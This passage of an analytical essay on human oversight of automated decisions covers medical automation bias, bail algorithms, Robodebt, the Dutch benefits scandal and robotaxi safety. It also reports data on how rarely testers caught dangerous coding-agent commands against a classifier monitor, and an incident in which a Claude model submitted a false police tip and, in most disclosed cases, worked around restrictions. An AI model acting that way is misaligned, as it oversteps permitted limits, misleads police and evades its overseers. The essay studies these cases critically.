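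The physicians gave the drug to 89 percent of the patients with the "high" label and 56 percent of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the correct answer was 50 for both. Physicians who considered the AI more reliable, or who viewed AI in general more positively, did not follow the labels significantly more than the rest.

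A wrong label can produce evidence that seems to support it. At those treatment rates, a physician would see about 19 of the 30 "high" patients recover but only about 14 of the others, because she treated fewer of the others. To discover the mistake, she would have to compare treated patients across the two groups, and untreated patients separately. Similarly, a county that sends investigators mainly to families with high scores will find more neglected children among those families even if the scores are no better than chance.

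The second experiment, with 118 physicians, used a drug that did nothing, and 70 percent of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the "high" patients and 47.2 for the others, when the correct answer was zero. So immediate feedback, which most experiments with AI advice leave out, did not lead the physicians to correct the labels or to stop believing that the drug worked.

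Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI when choosing treatments may have been sensible, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease and medicine trains doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This justification is weaker for the ratings at the end, when the physicians were asked only what they had seen.

### What vignettes leave out

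These experiments contain far more errors than a hospital would tolerate. The advice was wrong in half of one group's cases in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, and in 12 of the last 40 mammograms. Such high error rates exaggerate the total harm. If a wrong recommendation lowers a physician's score by 23 points, an AI that is wrong half of the time lowers her average score by almost 12 points, while one that is wrong in 5 percent of cases lowers it by about one. But frequent errors give people a reason to become suspicious. If doctors behave like the people in Wolfe's experiment, they may miss a larger share of the errors at work, where errors are rarer.

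A doctor at work also has ways of catching errors that a vignette doesn't offer. She can examine the patient again, order a test or ask a colleague, and she may reconsider the diagnosis if a treatment fails. She also knows that a mistake could injure somebody. On the other hand, the physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes for each case, and they knew they were in a study. An experiment that lasts an hour or two cannot show how a year of mostly correct advice affects a doctor's vigilance.

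The planted errors may not resemble real ones either. Researchers have to write mistakes that a competent doctor could catch, because otherwise the experiment couldn't test whether doctors catch them. A language model's own mistakes may be easier or much harder to spot. So the trials show that wrong advice from an AI can mislead trained doctors, but their percentages are poor estimates of how often this happens on a ward.

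### Whether skill fades

Colonoscopy provides evidence from real patients. Some hospitals use AI that marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen during the examination. A 2025 Polish study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* also discusses, looked at colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed *without* AI. Before their hospitals introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of these examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 percent.

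Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline in Norway. Their trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
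|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors while they had AI was statistically significant. Between the first and last phases, six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same. The trial could have missed a modest loss of skill, partly because some inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase.

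Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they were measured, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. This would be reassuring for a hospital whose system breaks down for several months, but less reassuring about oversight, because a reviewer has to catch errors while using the system. The Polish study is also weaker evidence of cause than the Norwegian one, because it compares different periods, and the patients or the hospitals' routines may have changed between them.

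Neither study tested whether doctors had become worse at recognizing the AI's mistakes. Finding a polyp without help and rejecting a false alarm are related skills, but a doctor could lose one and keep the other.

### Approving what an agent asks to do

AI coding agents ask for permission before many of their actions, so their developers can measure how often people approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests. Most of the requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users also rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans, so they don't approve everything it proposes.

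Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior Anthropic was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. An automated classifier, a program that sorts requests into safe and dangerous, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

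The testers would have added little as a second check. They refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The comparison doesn't cover safe commands, which a classifier can also block by mistake.

Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The drop looks like fatigue or habit, but some of it could arise because testers who approve everything quickly also get through more requests.

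Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the requests with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. A developer whose own database is at risk may read the requests more carefully. But 62 percent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which run directly on the computer. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to live systems.

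Other data suggest that people shift their attention rather than simply give it up. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users who approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong. This is a move from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop oversight. In a June 2026 study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and 20 percent of those about how to do it.

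Stanford researchers found something similar outside programming in an analysis of Claude conversations, which Anthropic summarizes. More than half of the conversations involved work that affects other people or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, the person set the direction, and people usually adapted what Claude wrote instead of using it verbatim. Someone who rewrites a draft has at least read it, but they can reword a letter to a mother without checking whether the allegation in it is true.

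This is a reason for an agent in a county office to ask the supervisor only about the plan and the few steps nobody can undo, such as sending that letter.

### Judging first and reading explanations

The most obvious remedy is to have reviewers form their own view before they see the machine's. An experiment by Orson Xu and colleagues, published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, supports this. Nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, even if it gave a convincing explanation. But both laypeople and physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer first, and physicians did so especially when it came with an explanation.

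The heart-sound experiment tested the remedy directly by having some physicians form a view before they saw the AI's answer. This did not improve their performance. In the last stage they were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. The whole study had only 48 physicians, too few to conclude that judging first does harm. The researchers had deliberately mismatched the sounds and the images in that stage, and judging first may not help much when physicians doubt what they heard, because they then have little basis for rejecting a confident answer.

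A lighter version is to ask people for their reasons. MIT IDE's *2026 IDE Annual Conference* (2026) mentions research by Renée Richardson Gosline's group in which people who had to state their rationale before acting changed their behavior without losing much time. That change doesn't show that they caught more errors. Berger and colleagues propose having one person judge without seeing the AI's answer and another settle any disagreement. This avoids asking anyone to defend a first impression, but they have only simulated it.

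Explanations have a poor record of helping people catch an AI's errors. In the skin experiment, they raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13 percent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 percent when it was wrong. With an accurate enough AI, laypeople would still become more accurate on average, but they would not get better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate, and that very technical or very simple explanations can increase misplaced trust. They recommend explanations that make users verify something themselves.

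That advice works better for claims that the screener can check against records. A language model can link the claim that a father has called three times to the three call records, which she can open in seconds, but it has no record to link to the claim that he sounds insincere.

### Warnings about particular cases

A more promising remedy tells the reviewer where to look for errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained planted errors in three of them. The treatment group saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on benchmark tests. For each case, they also saw a color-coded accuracy rating (using traffic-light colors), averaged from three language models of different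 families.

Those physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The interval is wide, so the benefit could be large or barely noticeable. The trial tested both cues together, so its results can't separate their effects.

The warning light relies on other models to check the first, so it can help only if they detect the error. They may detect an error that a researcher planted more easily than one they would have made themselves. Strimling and colleagues found that different models tend to misjudge the same social situations, so three models might all give a green light to the same misreading of a frightened grandmother. That green light could make the physician or screener less careful than they would be with no light.

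If the ratings are good, a hospital could use them to correct the recommendation before the physician sees it, which makes it less clear what she adds. The best reason to involve her is that a yellow or red light can prompt her to collect new information, for example by asking the patient another question.

### Planted errors, practice and caseload

Planting known errors among real cases, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest for agents, is a proven way to measure a reviewer's vigilance, since most of these experiments used it. The experiments do not show that planting errors makes people more vigilant, but it might, because it makes errors less rare. If one recommendation in 100 is wrong and an employer adds four planted errors for every 100, the reviewer sees five times as many errors. She would also find out when she had missed a planted error, which often doesn't happen with real ones.

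An employer needs a fair number of planted cases to learn much from them. If a reviewer catches 30 out of 50, or 60 percent, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 74 percent. The employer also has to remove every planted case from the system before anyone acts on it. That is easy with a mammogram but harder with a report about a child, because another employee might start making calls.

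The usual proposal for preventing deskilling is regular practice without AI. The World Economic Forum article proposes requiring this of professionals who supervise AI, much as pilots must sometimes fly without autopilot, but it doesn't test the idea. The Polish colonoscopy study gives some reason to doubt that it would work. The doctors still did some examinations without AI, and they began finding fewer adenomas in those examinations. Planned and scored practice might work better than incidental unaided work.

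The evidence for limiting how many decisions each reviewer makes is also indirect. Duke Health's *Comment* lists time to assess a system's output among four conditions for meaningful oversight, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands as requests accumulated. But Anthropic did not assign testers to long and short sessions and compare them, so an employer can't use its figures to decide where to set a limit. A county could test a limit by randomly giving some screeners a smaller caseload for a few months, planting the same errors in everyone's files, and counting how many each group caught.

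## What has happened in courts, agencies and firms

Allegheny County ran a similar test by accident. After it introduced its screening tool, a software fault caused screeners to see wrong scores for real families. The fault made some database queries return zeros, so a parent with a long history could appear to have none.

### Wrong scores at the Allegheny hotline

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that screeners saw up to December 2017 with the scores the tool should have shown. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were more than 12 points too low on the 20-point scale. The comparison left out reports that the law required the county to investigate.

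The screeners used their own judgment as well as the tool. Among reports with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and about 30 percent of the rest. Investigators then accepted more than half of the first group for services, compared with 15 percent of the others. Investigators don't see the score, so their decisions are a useful check on the screeners.

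Scores that were too high misled screeners more than scores that were too low. The tool labeled some reports "mandatory", which meant a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close them. Screeners investigated 66 percent of all reports with this label and 57 percent of those labeled by mistake. Below the top range of scores, an inflated score made little difference to how often they investigated. So screeners protected children whose risk the tool had underestimated better than they protected families whose risk it had overestimated.

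The screeners knew what the caller had said, which the tool did not, and they could open the county's records, which still showed the correct history where the tool had read zero. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. The study can't separate these advantages, but a screener who opens a file and finds five earlier reports doesn't need social intelligence to doubt a score of 3. The case is therefore strong evidence for giving reviewers their own access to the facts, but weaker evidence that they contribute an understanding of people. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether screeners who start work after a tool arrives will learn to read the records as well as these screeners did.

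Workers can catch wrong scores without noticing that the software is broken. The screen showed only a number. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that seeing the inputs might have helped workers detect the fault, but might also have led them to trust those inputs and stop checking the records.

The study's benchmark is the score a working tool would have given, which may not match a family's actual situation. The results show that people can compensate for a broken tool, but they don't show that overriding a working one improves decisions. The tool seemed to improve people's choices. The county investigated about 45 percent of reports both before and after the tool was introduced, but the share of investigations that led to new services rose from 18 to 21 percent.

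### Bail judges and the missing outcomes

American bail judges often override algorithms that work as intended. The judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and an algorithm estimates the risk that the defendant will miss court or be arrested for a new crime. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges released 54 percent of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining, either outright or on conditions or bail, and rejected 12 percent of its recommendations to release.

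Nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so part of the evidence is missing, as it is for the reports that a county closes. Angelova and colleagues assumed first that every detained defendant would have behaved well, and then that every one would have misbehaved. Depending on the assumption, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0 to 98 percent.

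They narrowed the range by using the way the court assigns cases. Among defendants arrested at similar times, it is close to chance which judge gets the case, so the judges see similar mixes of people. Some judges release nearly everyone. By plotting each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate and extending the line to 100 percent, the researchers estimated what would happen if the court released everybody. They repeated this for the defendants below each risk score, which gave them an estimate for the algorithm at any release rate. For each judge they then calculated

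difference = misconduct rate among those she released − estimated rate if the algorithm had released the same share

Suppose a judge releases 80 percent of defendants, and 17 percent of those released misbehave. If the algorithm released the same share, an estimated 14 percent would misbehave, so her rate is 3 percentage points higher. Comparing them at the same release rate prevents a judge from looking less accurate just because she is more lenient.

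On this measure, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and their discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 points. About 69 percent did worse than if they had released people at random, though the standard error on that figure is 14 points. Estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to identify the 10 percent who beat the algorithm, so a court could not easily reserve overrides for its best judges.

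These judges had much less information than Allegheny's screeners. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, then announced the decision by video in a session that usually lasted less than five minutes. They typically asked the defendant no questions. The study is therefore a poor test of what a judge could learn by talking to a defendant, but it measures how judges performed in a busy court.

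### What the better judges did

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and had similar politics and experience, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among them. The better judges and the others used the facts in the algorithm in nearly the same way but differed in how they used facts it left out.

The weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or had a warning recorded by a pretrial officer, although both facts did predict misconduct. They also overreacted to other defendants' cases. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 points over the next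 four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and money. The better judges were also more likely to order drug or alcohol treatment or supervision, and less likely to demand cash. Asking why a particular person might miss court is closer to social intelligence than counting past arrests, so these findings give some support to the idea that people can contribute it. But Angelova and colleagues call their evidence on the judges' behavior suggestive. Treatment might also have prevented some misconduct, in which case these judges were better at helping defendants, and not necessarily at predicting their behavior.

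Pressure from outside the courtroom also affects overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct changed little. A natural explanation is that judges fear headlines about people they released against advice. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommendations of leniency raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. Albright compared cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation, and the results fit the idea that a recommendation makes a decision less risky for the judge. If so, judges may follow a system's advice for the protection it offers as well as because they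 have confidence in it.

### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced results more favorable to the judge. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analyzed 1,891 first-arrest cases in which chance determined whether the judge saw a risk assessment. The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the person without a deposit. The assessment used age and nine facts about criminal history to recommend one or the other.

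Random assignment partly solves the problem of missing outcomes. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, and the same unknown number in each would behave well on a signature bond. If the judge gives a bond to 550 of those who would behave well without the assessment and 560 with it, the assessment has spared ten people needless cash bail. The researchers can count the people who received a bond and behaved well, so they know the difference is ten even though they can't tell how many others received cash bail needlessly.

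Seeing the assessment made the judge agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often but did not significantly change the rate of wrong decisions. The assessment alone would have done worse than the judge. Because the software never set bail by itself for any group of defendants, Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range for its performance, but even at the favorable end of that range, it would have imposed substantially more needless cash bail. A large language model they tested on the same cases also did worse than the judge. They used interim data and present the results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings.

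This study and the study of the 62 judges measured different things, so their results do not necessarily conflict. Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm to each judge's own release rate and compared how well the two ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the assessment at the county's cutoff and counted needless cash bail as an error as bad as a missed offense. The assessment recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25 percent. Its poor result may therefore come partly from a severe cutoff, which a county could change without putting a human in the loop. While that cutoff was in place, though, a judge who ignored much of the advice protected some defendants from needless cash bail.

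In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) finds that, across the wider literature, AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Supporters of risk scores and people who fear that judges will defer to them have both tended to expect larger effects.

### When the advice discriminates

People in the loop are supposed to protect accuracy, and European lawmakers also expect them to prevent discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether they do. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a paid online experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants. The choices were not part of their real work, but most of them had relevant experience.

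The applicants were 528 real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had done well. Some worked alone, while others received recommendations from either a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality or a "fair" one that did not. The generic AI strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals who had an AI which kind it was, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

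The warning did not make the professionals more cautious. They were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Professionals who worked alone favored women and Germans. With the generic AI, professionals discriminated against women and Italians. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but nationality still affected professionals' choices.

The professionals followed neither system closely, so automation bias does not fully explain this. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either AI. A recommendation can therefore shift decisions across a large group even though people often reject it. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices as much with an AI as without one, so the fair system did not stop them from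 discriminating.

In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. They also asked for guidance on when to override and feedback on how their choices turned out. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

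### Recruiters who could search for themselves

Denmark's largest job portal, Jobindex, had a better experience. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for candidates for a vacancy, and since 2023 an AI has offered them 100 suggestions before they start. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared the results for 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. Their measure is the share of available women who are selected, divided by the share of available men who are selected, so a ratio of 1 means parity. If recruiters contact 8 percent of the women and 10 percent of the men, the ratio is 0.8.

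In the 37,070 vacancies for which recruiters looked at the suggestions, the ratios were as follows:

| Candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| The AI's top suggestions, without human choice | 0.710 |
| Those whom recruiters contacted from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| Those whom recruiters then found by searching | 0.876 |
| Everyone whom recruiters contacted | 0.854 |

When recruiters skipped the suggestions and only searched, the ratio was 0.813. Recruiters chose when to look at the suggestions, partly according to the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed, so the two sets of vacancies may differ. This makes the ratio weak evidence that people and AI together are fairer than people alone. The comparison within the table is more reliable, because all four rows cover the same vacancies. There, recruiters' choices moved the results toward parity, both when they picked from the list and when they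 went beyond it.

Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender from its recruiters. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the AI may have learned its preference for men from an earlier period, when recruiters could still see names and photographs. If so, the software was preserving a human bias that the company had already taken steps to reduce. The professionals in the European experiment saw each applicant's gender and had to pick one of two people, whereas Jobindex's recruiters contacted about 23 people per vacancy and could reject the whole list.

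Parity doesn't mean each candidate was treated fairly. The measure compares selections with all the CVs online, so a month with many vacancies for electricians could lower the ratio even if no recruiter was biased. It also doesn't show whether the people contacted were the best candidates, or who got the job. Kaya works for Jobindex, which has an interest in the result.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme replaced compliance officers with software in checking welfare recipients' income. Centrelink, the agency that pays welfare benefits, compared the income people had reported every two weeks with their annual income in tax records. Before the scheme, a compliance officer investigated discrepancies and could ask an employer for missing details. From 2016, software sent the person a letter asking them to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not respond, the software divided their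 annual income evenly across the year and used the result to calculate a debt.

That calculation fails for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, when she correctly claimed benefits. The software would average her income over all 26 and calculate that she had A$1,000 of undeclared income in each fortnight she claimed. People in her position had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old.

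An officer who knew that casual workers' income varies from month to month could have seen the problem at once, and some did. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned the head of her department about it in 2017. Members of the tribunal that heard appeals also ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal these rulings, but it kept using the method on everyone else, so people who reviewed individual cases found the error but corrected it only for those who had appealed.

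People also oversaw the scheme as a whole, and their failure was more serious. The royal commission that investigated Robodebt called it "neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report. It reported that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. The government went ahead, and did not concede that such a debt was unlawful until a test case in November 2019. A Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

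The software did not need advanced AI, and a better model would not have given the scheme the legal authority it lacked. Restoring the officers' checks would probably have stopped many false debts, but it would also have made the scheme much slower. The government had adopted the scheme to recover more money with less staff time.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents an allowance toward childcare, and people remained involved in checking the claims for fraud. In *The limits of AI*, Bhardwaj writes that AI flagged thousands of innocent families as potential fraudsters, which is true but leaves out much of what officials did.

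From 2013, a model gave applications a risk score, and those with the highest scores went to an official for review. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the model treated non-Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and that the official was not told why a family had scored highly. There was formally a human in the loop, but the official started with a family under suspicion and could not tell whether this was because of a doubtful invoice or a foreign passport.

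The tax authority's reading of the law then did even more damage. A parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs lost the entire allowance. A mother with an allowance of €10,000 who was €500 short could have to repay all €10,000. Even an official who fully understood her situation and saw that her mistake was honest would have applied that rule. The country's highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019.

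Human investigators also chose targets without the model. In one operation, they suspected a childminding agency and stopped the allowances of hundreds of parents who used it. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the tax authority, lawmakers and the courts had contributed to an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the next month. Tens of thousands of parents had suffered, many of them from large debts.

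Officials in this case had authority over each file, but they lacked the information to question the score and were not free to reduce the penalty. Requiring a person to approve every decision would have changed little, because people were already making many of them.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

An AI agent's error may take effect without anyone checking it first. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this case in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with others in which Claude had acted on real websites during tests and internal work. In most of these cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

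The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic described the overall effects of these incidents as minimal. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A tip does not lead directly to an arrest, since detectives would have to follow it up first, but a plausible falsehood could have wasted their time or drawn attention to an innocent person.

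No one approved the tip before it went out, and no one who was watching stopped it. Anthropic's staff found it only when they looked back, which is oversight from over the loop. Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which prevents a repeat during testing without requiring anyone to read every action. This limit can't be used for an agent that needs the internet to do its job, such as one that writes to parents for a county.

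### Where discretion helped

Human discretion helped where people could gather information themselves or look beyond the options the system gave them. Allegheny's screeners could open the records, and Jobindex's recruiters could run another search. The Wisconsin judge resisted a recommendation that was often too severe, and about a tenth of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city made better decisions than the algorithm by using details it did not use.

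Human review added error or bias where people had the same information as the system and filled the gaps with their own habits. Most of the bail judges gave too much weight to a missing telephone number or a recent violent case. The professionals in the European experiment were influenced by their own preferences and by some of the AI's.

No one exercised discretion when Robodebt's software raised a debt or when Claude sent its tip, and a person at either point might have prevented the harm. In the Dutch case a person was already there, but she could not question the score or make an exception to the rule.

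## What human review costs and where to spend it

The Australian government adopted Robodebt to save staff time, and as a result it demanded money from people who owed nothing. An agency can also spend so much staff time reviewing sound decisions that it has too little left for doubtful ones. The fourth premise of the argument for human-in-the-loop control is that the benefit of human review outweighs the delay, cost and new errors it brings. This may be true of only some of an agency's decisions.

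### Wages, delay and attention

Wages are the easiest cost to count. If software made Allegheny County's daily intake decisions, about 80 of them, and an employee spent half an hour reviewing each one, the reviews would take 40 hours a day, or five full-time reviewers.

Delay is a cost to whoever is waiting. Kandikatla and Radeljić, who recommend human review for riskier systems, concede that it can slow decisions in a medical emergency. Delay also grows faster than the workload. Suppose files reach a reviewer at random times and some take longer than others. In the simplest model of a queue,

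average time from arrival to decision = 1 ÷ (files she can review per hour − files that arrive per hour)

If a reviewer can check ten files an hour and eight arrive, each file takes half an hour on average, including the wait. If 9.5 arrive, it takes two hours, although the reviewer has only 19 percent more work. An office that saves on wages by keeping its reviewers almost fully busy will therefore have long waits and give its reviewers a reason to hurry.

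Reviewers' attention is also limited. In the workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check them all, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses. These are participants' impressions, since the workshops didn't measure how many errors each approach caught.

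The remaining cost, the right decisions that a reviewer changes to wrong ones, appears in no budget.

### Decisions that cannot wait

In *Is Human In The Loop AI Doomed?* (Kennesaw State University, 2021), Bill Franks argues that case-by-case approval fails where decisions are fast, numerous and serious. Nobody can approve every movement of a driverless car's brakes, for example. Franks would have people monitor the system's overall performance and be able to switch it off. He also argues that a country attacked by a swarm of drones could not defend itself if a person had to approve every shot. As he recognizes, this reasoning is dangerous because each side's speed gives the other a reason to give up human approval.

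Speed also makes it dangerous to leave unclear whether the person or the machine has the final say. On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane were approaching each other at the same altitude over Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both had an automatic collision warning system. These systems exchange signals so that one instructs its crew to climb and the other instructs its crew to descend.

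The Tupolev's system told its crew to climb, but a Swiss air traffic controller had told them to descend. On the cockpit recording, one crew member points out the instruction to climb, and another replies that the controller is guiding them down. They descended, and so did the Boeing's crew, who were obeying their own system. The planes collided about half a minute after the Tupolev's crew acknowledged the controller's instruction, according to AINonline's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008). All 71 people on the two planes died. Sixty of them were passengers on the Tupolev, according to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account by the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

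The planes collided because the Boeing's crew followed its warning system while the other crew followed the controller. Without a warning system, the Boeing would have stayed level and the controller's instruction might have worked. The warnings would probably have worked if both crews had followed them.

German investigators criticized the Swiss air traffic company, Skyguide, for its controller training and safety management, as FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports. They also found that international rules were unclear on how pilots should respond to collision-avoidance warnings, so regulators and manufacturers had interpreted the rules differently. The International Civil Aviation Organization now agrees that crews should obey the warning rather than the controller, according to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii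 2937*, a page on a pilot's website.

Like Petrov's false alarm, this is a single memorable case, so it doesn't show how often controllers or warning systems are right. It does support the narrower point that when two parties must coordinate within seconds, one party's override can undermine instructions that were right for both. Everyone therefore needs to know beforehand which instruction to follow.

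### The record of driverless cars

Moor's imagined computer drivers, which crash far less than people do, now have a real counterpart. Waymo runs taxis with nobody at the wheel in several American cities, and by the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles. Waymo compares their crashes with an estimate for average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. Its published rates and differences imply roughly these numbers:

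| Crashes involving | Waymo's cars | Human drivers (estimate) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |

The human estimate leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. It also adjusts for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Waymo made no such adjustment for serious crashes, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are. But the estimate doesn't adjust for the time of day, and the human average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that found 90 percent fewer injury claims for its cars than for recent models driven by people, so old cars are unlikely to explain much of the gap.

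*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, supports the company. It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The 68 percent figure varied by city, from 76 percent fewer in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. It also depends on the researchers' judgment that a reasonable person would have reported 22 percent of 736 crashes involving several companies.

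Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for other companies' cars. *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (Axios, 2026) adds that, because reporting is inconsistent, there is no common standard for judging the companies' safety claims.

The dispute over Waymo's safety is partly about whether to count serious injuries or deaths. *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, published in The Argument, bases its claim on a serious-injury rate about one-tenth that of human drivers. Zipper (2026) is skeptical in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon, told The New Republic for *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that Waymo would have to drive a billion miles before anyone could judge its effect on deaths.

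The difficulty is that fatal crashes are rare. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, uses a rough human rate of one fatal crash per 100 million miles. At that rate,

chance of no fatal crash in *N* million miles = *e*^(−*N*/100)

The chance of having no fatal crashes by luck falls below 5 percent, the usual statistical standard, only after 300 million miles. At 271 million miles it is almost 7 percent, so even a perfect record would fall just short. A single fatal crash would raise the distance needed to about 474 million miles. So there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers do on the same streets, but not yet enough evidence to compare deaths.

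### What remote staff do

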